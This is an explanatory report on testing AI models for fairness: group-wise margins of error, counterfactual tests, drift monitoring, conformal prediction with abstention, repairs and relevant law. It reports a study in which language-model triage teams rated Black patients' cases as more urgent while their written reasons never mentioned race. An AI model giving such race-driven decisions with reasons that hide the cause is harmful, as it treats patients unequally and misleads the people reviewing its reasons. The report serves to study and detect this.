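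Before relying on a model, a hospital can run it without showing staff the outputs, then compare those outputs with the diagnoses doctors reach on their own. If doctors saw the outputs, some would agree with wrong ones, and the model would seem more accurate than it is.

The hospital also has to check people the model did not flag. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 80 of those turn out to be ill. If nobody examines the other 900, the hospital knows the model's precision but not how many ill people the model missed. If doctors examine a random 100 of the 900 and find two who are ill, that suggests about 18 missed patients in all and a sensitivity of 80/98, or 82%. Because this estimate is based on only two cases, the true number of missed patients could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 63, and the sensitivity anywhere from 56% to 97%.

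### How certain is each group's result?

The same uncertainty affects any comparison between groups. For an error rate p measured on n people, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model has a 10% error rate when tested on 100 people, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.059, or about 6 percentage points. The true rate could be from about 4% to 16%. Halving the margin requires testing four times as many people.

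For a difference between two groups, the two uncertainties combine:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of 900 people in one group and 10% of 100 people in another. The 5-point gap has a margin of error of 6 points, so a developer could truthfully report no statistically significant difference, even though the smaller group's error rate might be three times the larger group's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%, the developer would need nearly 700 people in each group.

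Some rates depend on only part of a group. If ten of the 100 people in the smaller group are ill and the model misses one, the measured false negative rate is 10%, but the true rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%. (This range comes from an exact calculation, because the simple formula is unreliable for such small numbers.) A model with no errors in 100 cases could still have a true error rate of 3%.

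Even with 2,500 test questions, *DUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026) found wide margins of error for the gaps between groups. It studied systems in which a language model answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays with the help of specialised tools, such as one that outlines parts of the image. It estimated the margins by bootstrapping, which meant redrawing the test cases at random 1,000 times and recalculating each gap.

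Qwen3-VL's accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between patients under 60 and older ones, but its equalized-odds gap was 20.8 points, with an interval from 8.9 to 33.7. Some of that gap is noise, because the measure ignores the direction of a difference, so it can't fall below zero and chance pushes it upwards. Most of the other equalized-odds gaps in the study were between 9 and 14 points, and a good part of those may be noise too.

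An evaluator who expects a group to be too small for reliable results can deliberately test more people from it, or pool results from several months or hospitals. Neither method helps when nobody recorded who belongs to the group, or when the labels are wrong for one group.

### Changing one detail in the whole system

A counterfactual test should cover everything between the input and the decision, including the instructions, the cut-off and any other models involved. The hiring models that Karvonen and Marks studied looked fair until the prompts included details that a real employer would add.

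Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested teams of language models that decided how urgently emergency patients needed care. They took 120 real cases and made versions that differed only in the word for the patient's race. In each team, five copies of one model rated the case on a five-level urgency scale, discussed it for two rounds, and passed their ratings to a final step that made the decision. The researchers tried five models and four patterns of discussion, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times. In one pattern every copy read all the others' answers, and in another each copy read only the answers of the one before it.

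In 57 of the 60 runs, the average decision over the 120 cases was more urgent for the Black version than for the White one. In the other three, the averages were equal. But before any discussion, the word changed the agents' typical rating in only 6% to 11% of comparisons, as the table shows. The last column gives the range of average gaps in the teams' final decisions across the four patterns of discussion.

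| Model | Initial ratings that changed | More urgent for Black version | More urgent for White version | Gap in final decisions (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.019–0.069 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.039–0.058 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.039–0.061 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.031–0.064 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.025–0.042 |

A gap of 0.05 would result if five patients in every 100 moved up one level and nobody moved down. That is small, but when a patient moves up only because of a word about race, someone else in a crowded emergency department waits longer.

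All 60 runs used the same 120 cases, so they are not 60 independent pieces of evidence. The models also did poorly when working alone, matching the urgency level in the hospital's records only 35% to 44% of the time, so a hospital would be unlikely to use them as they are. Still, the direction of the result was the same for every model, so chance in any one model is unlikely to explain it.

Comparing accuracy by race would not have revealed the problem, since the decisions were about equally close to the hospital's records for both versions. Nor would reading the agents' reasons. In a rerun with written reasons, the two versions got different decisions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 reasons behind them mentioned race. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering" because each decision looks reasonable until the two versions are compared.

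Several obvious fixes failed. When the researchers told the final step to be fair, or deleted every mention of race from its input, the gap changed by about 0.02 at most. By then race had already affected the agents' ratings. Telling every agent to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Giving each of the five agents a different version of the patient worked better, provided all the agents could read one another's answers. This reduced the gap between the agent that saw a Black patient and the one that saw a White patient by 67% to 94%. When each agent read only the previous agent's answer, the gap grew in three of the five models. A simpler remedy was to remove race from the case before any agent read it. This necessarily closes the gap between cases that differ only in race, and it hardly changed accuracy, but it would be less effective if other details in the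 record revealed the patient's race.

Testing a system's parts separately can also make the system look worse than it is. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two language models negotiate how to share intensive-care beds, ventilators and nursing hours among eight patients. Neither model's own proposal was adequate by the researchers' ethical standards, but the allocation the models agreed on could meet fairness criteria that neither would have met alone.

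Once a test of the whole system finds a gap, testing the individual steps can help locate it. Xu and colleagues compared groups on only the questions where the X-ray system had used a particular tool. For the outlining tool, the accuracy gap reached 50 points in one case, although the overall gaps were only a few points. That figure may be based on few questions, but a developer can use it to decide which tool to examine first.

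A counterfactual test doesn't show whether either decision was right. Its result also applies only to the model version and instructions tested, so an employer should repeat the test when the supplier updates the model or when anyone rewrites the instructions.

### Monitoring a model in use

A model that passes every test can still fail a year later, so monitoring should compare new cases with a baseline from the original test, separately for each group. The model's inputs and outputs are available immediately for this comparison. If the share of women the model flags rises from 12% to 18% while the share of men stays the same, someone should find out whether more women are ill or something has gone wrong.

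For a numerical input such as age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of several methods reviewed by Motta, Li and colleagues, in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*. It measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

F(x) is the share of cases with a value of x or less, and D is the largest difference in F(x) between the two samples. If 40% of patients in the baseline were 50 or younger, compared with 25% this month, and no other age gives a bigger difference, D is 0.15. At the usual 5% level, the change is statistically significant when D exceeds roughly 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. With 1,000 patients in each, the threshold is about 0.06, so this change is significant.

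The limit depends heavily on the amount of data. With 100,000 cases in each sample, it is 0.006, and the test will raise alarms over changes too small to matter. For a minority group with 1,000 patients in the baseline and 50 this month, it is about 0.20, and the test would miss the same change in age. A hospital that tests 40 inputs every month should also expect about two false alarms each time. The test looks at one input at a time, so it can't detect a change in how inputs combine, which explanation shift can sometimes detect.

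The choice of baseline also matters. Some methods compare new cases with a fixed sample, and others with a moving window of recent cases. A moving window suits an input that changes with the seasons, but it can miss a slow decline because each month looks much like the one before.

None of this shows whether the model is still right. Motta and colleagues note that methods that need correct answers to detect concept shift are often impractical, because those answers aren't available. A lender may wait years to learn who repaid, and it never learns whether rejected applicants would have. If the model starts rejecting too many good applicants from one group, the repayment records won't show it. Treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm, because the doctor acts on it and the patient stays well.

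Experts can judge a random sample of recent cases each month. With 50 cases from a group and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error for one month is about 8 percentage points. After a year, with 600 cases, it is 2.4 points. A large rise in errors will show up quickly, but a moderate rise in a small group may take most of a year to confirm. A lender can also approve a few randomly chosen applicants from just below its cut-off, accepting some losses to learn how they repay.

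### Letting a person decide the unfamiliar cases

A model can abstain, which means passing a case to a person instead of answering. Since stated confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, the rule for abstaining needs some other support. Conformal prediction provides it by using cases with known answers to decide how many possible answers to list. Suppose a hospital wants the right diagnosis to be on the list 90% of the time:

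1. Take 99 patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data.
2. For each, compute a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and call the 90th one q.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than q.

If q is 0.7, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 85%, the list has one diagnosis. If it gives pneumonia 45% and heart failure 40%, the list has two, and the model passes the case to a doctor. It also does this if the list is empty.

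The method works because a new patient from the same distribution is equally likely to have the lowest score of the 100, the highest, or any rank in between. The chance of a score no higher than q is therefore 90%, however good or bad the model is. In general, with n known cases and an accepted error rate α, q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and:

P(correct answer is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

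The argument fails under distribution shift because new patients may tend to have higher scores than the old ones. If a quarter of patients at a new hospital score above 0.7, the right diagnosis will be on the list only 75% of the time. Doctors may not notice, because a model can assign high probability to a wrong diagnosis, so the lists don't necessarily get longer. Recomputing q from local patients restores the guarantee until the distribution shifts again.

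Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across all patients. The lists could include the right diagnosis for 95% of a group that makes up nine-tenths of patients and for only 45% of everyone else, and the total would still be 90%. Using a separate q for each group fixes this if there are enough known cases. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases the model handles alone. Out of 100 patients, 60 might get a single diagnosis, which is right for 52 of them. The other 40 get a longer list, which includes the right diagnosis for 38 of them. The total is 90, but the model is right for only 87% of the patients it handles alone.

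Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low can widen the gap in error rates between groups. Suppose a model is wrong for 100 of 1,000 people in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B, and it abstains on the 200 cases in each group where its confidence is lowest. Those cases include 80 of the errors in group A but only 20 in group B, because the model's confidence is usually high when it is wrong about group B. Among the remaining cases, the error rate is 20/800, or 2.5%, for group A and 180/800, or 22.5%, for group B. Group B's error rate was twice group A's before the model abstained, and is nine times group A's afterward.

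If the model is less accurate for group B and its confidence scores reflect this, it will pass more of that group's cases to human reviewers, and those people will wait longer for an answer. The wait depends on who is available to review the cases. Oladele and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 2.5 eye specialists per million people, while the World Health Organization recommends at least four. An eye-screening model trained mostly on patients elsewhere might abstain most often where the fewest doctors are available to take over. A clinic should therefore record, for each group, how often the model abstains, how accurate it is on the remaining cases and what happens to the people whose cases it passes on. Abstaining helps only if the reviewers do better on those cases than the model would have.

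### Repairs need testing too

The easiest fix is to change the cut-off, which could probably have helped the pneumonia model that flagged too many healthy people in Qatar and Bangladesh. However, a new cut-off can't make a model better at ranking patients.

Reweighting the old training data can't help with concept shift or with kinds of cases missing from that data. Retraining on local data can deal with both, but it needs many more correctly labeled cases, and the model may pick up new shortcuts or any bias in the local labels. Retraining only on recent data can also erase seasonal patterns. For example, a flu model retrained only on the last three months of data will have lost what it learned from the previous winter by the time the next one starts.

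Motta and colleagues used a simulated lender to show that retraining a model can improve one measure of its performance while worsening another. They generated 2,000 applicants with ages and incomes. At first, age was unrelated to income, and the correct decision depended on income alone. They then changed the data so that older applicants tended to have lower incomes and the correct decision also counted age against them. The original model became less accurate and less fair, with fairness measured mainly by demographic parity between people under 40 and the rest. Retraining the model to improve either accuracy or fairness made the other worse.

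The example itself creates part of the conflict, because its new "correct" decisions penalise age. A real lender should ask whether such decisions were right before training a model to copy them.

A repaired model should be tested on cases that weren't used in the repair. If a hospital tries 20 cut-offs on 100 patients and keeps the best, that cut-off will probably look better on those patients than on the next 100. The test should also cover groups that had no problem before, because retraining can improve the average while making some people's results worse.

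### What the law requires

Some of these checks are becoming legal duties. The EU's AI Act treats sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding on credit as high-risk uses, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The Act requires such systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and a 2026 amendment left its duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. But the amendment postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses like these and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, adds that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had been published by then. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias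 audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, report that state auditors found the city's enforcement ineffective in December 2025. The auditors found many more possible violations than the city had in the same sample of companies. The agency responsible now has more staff and money, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them.
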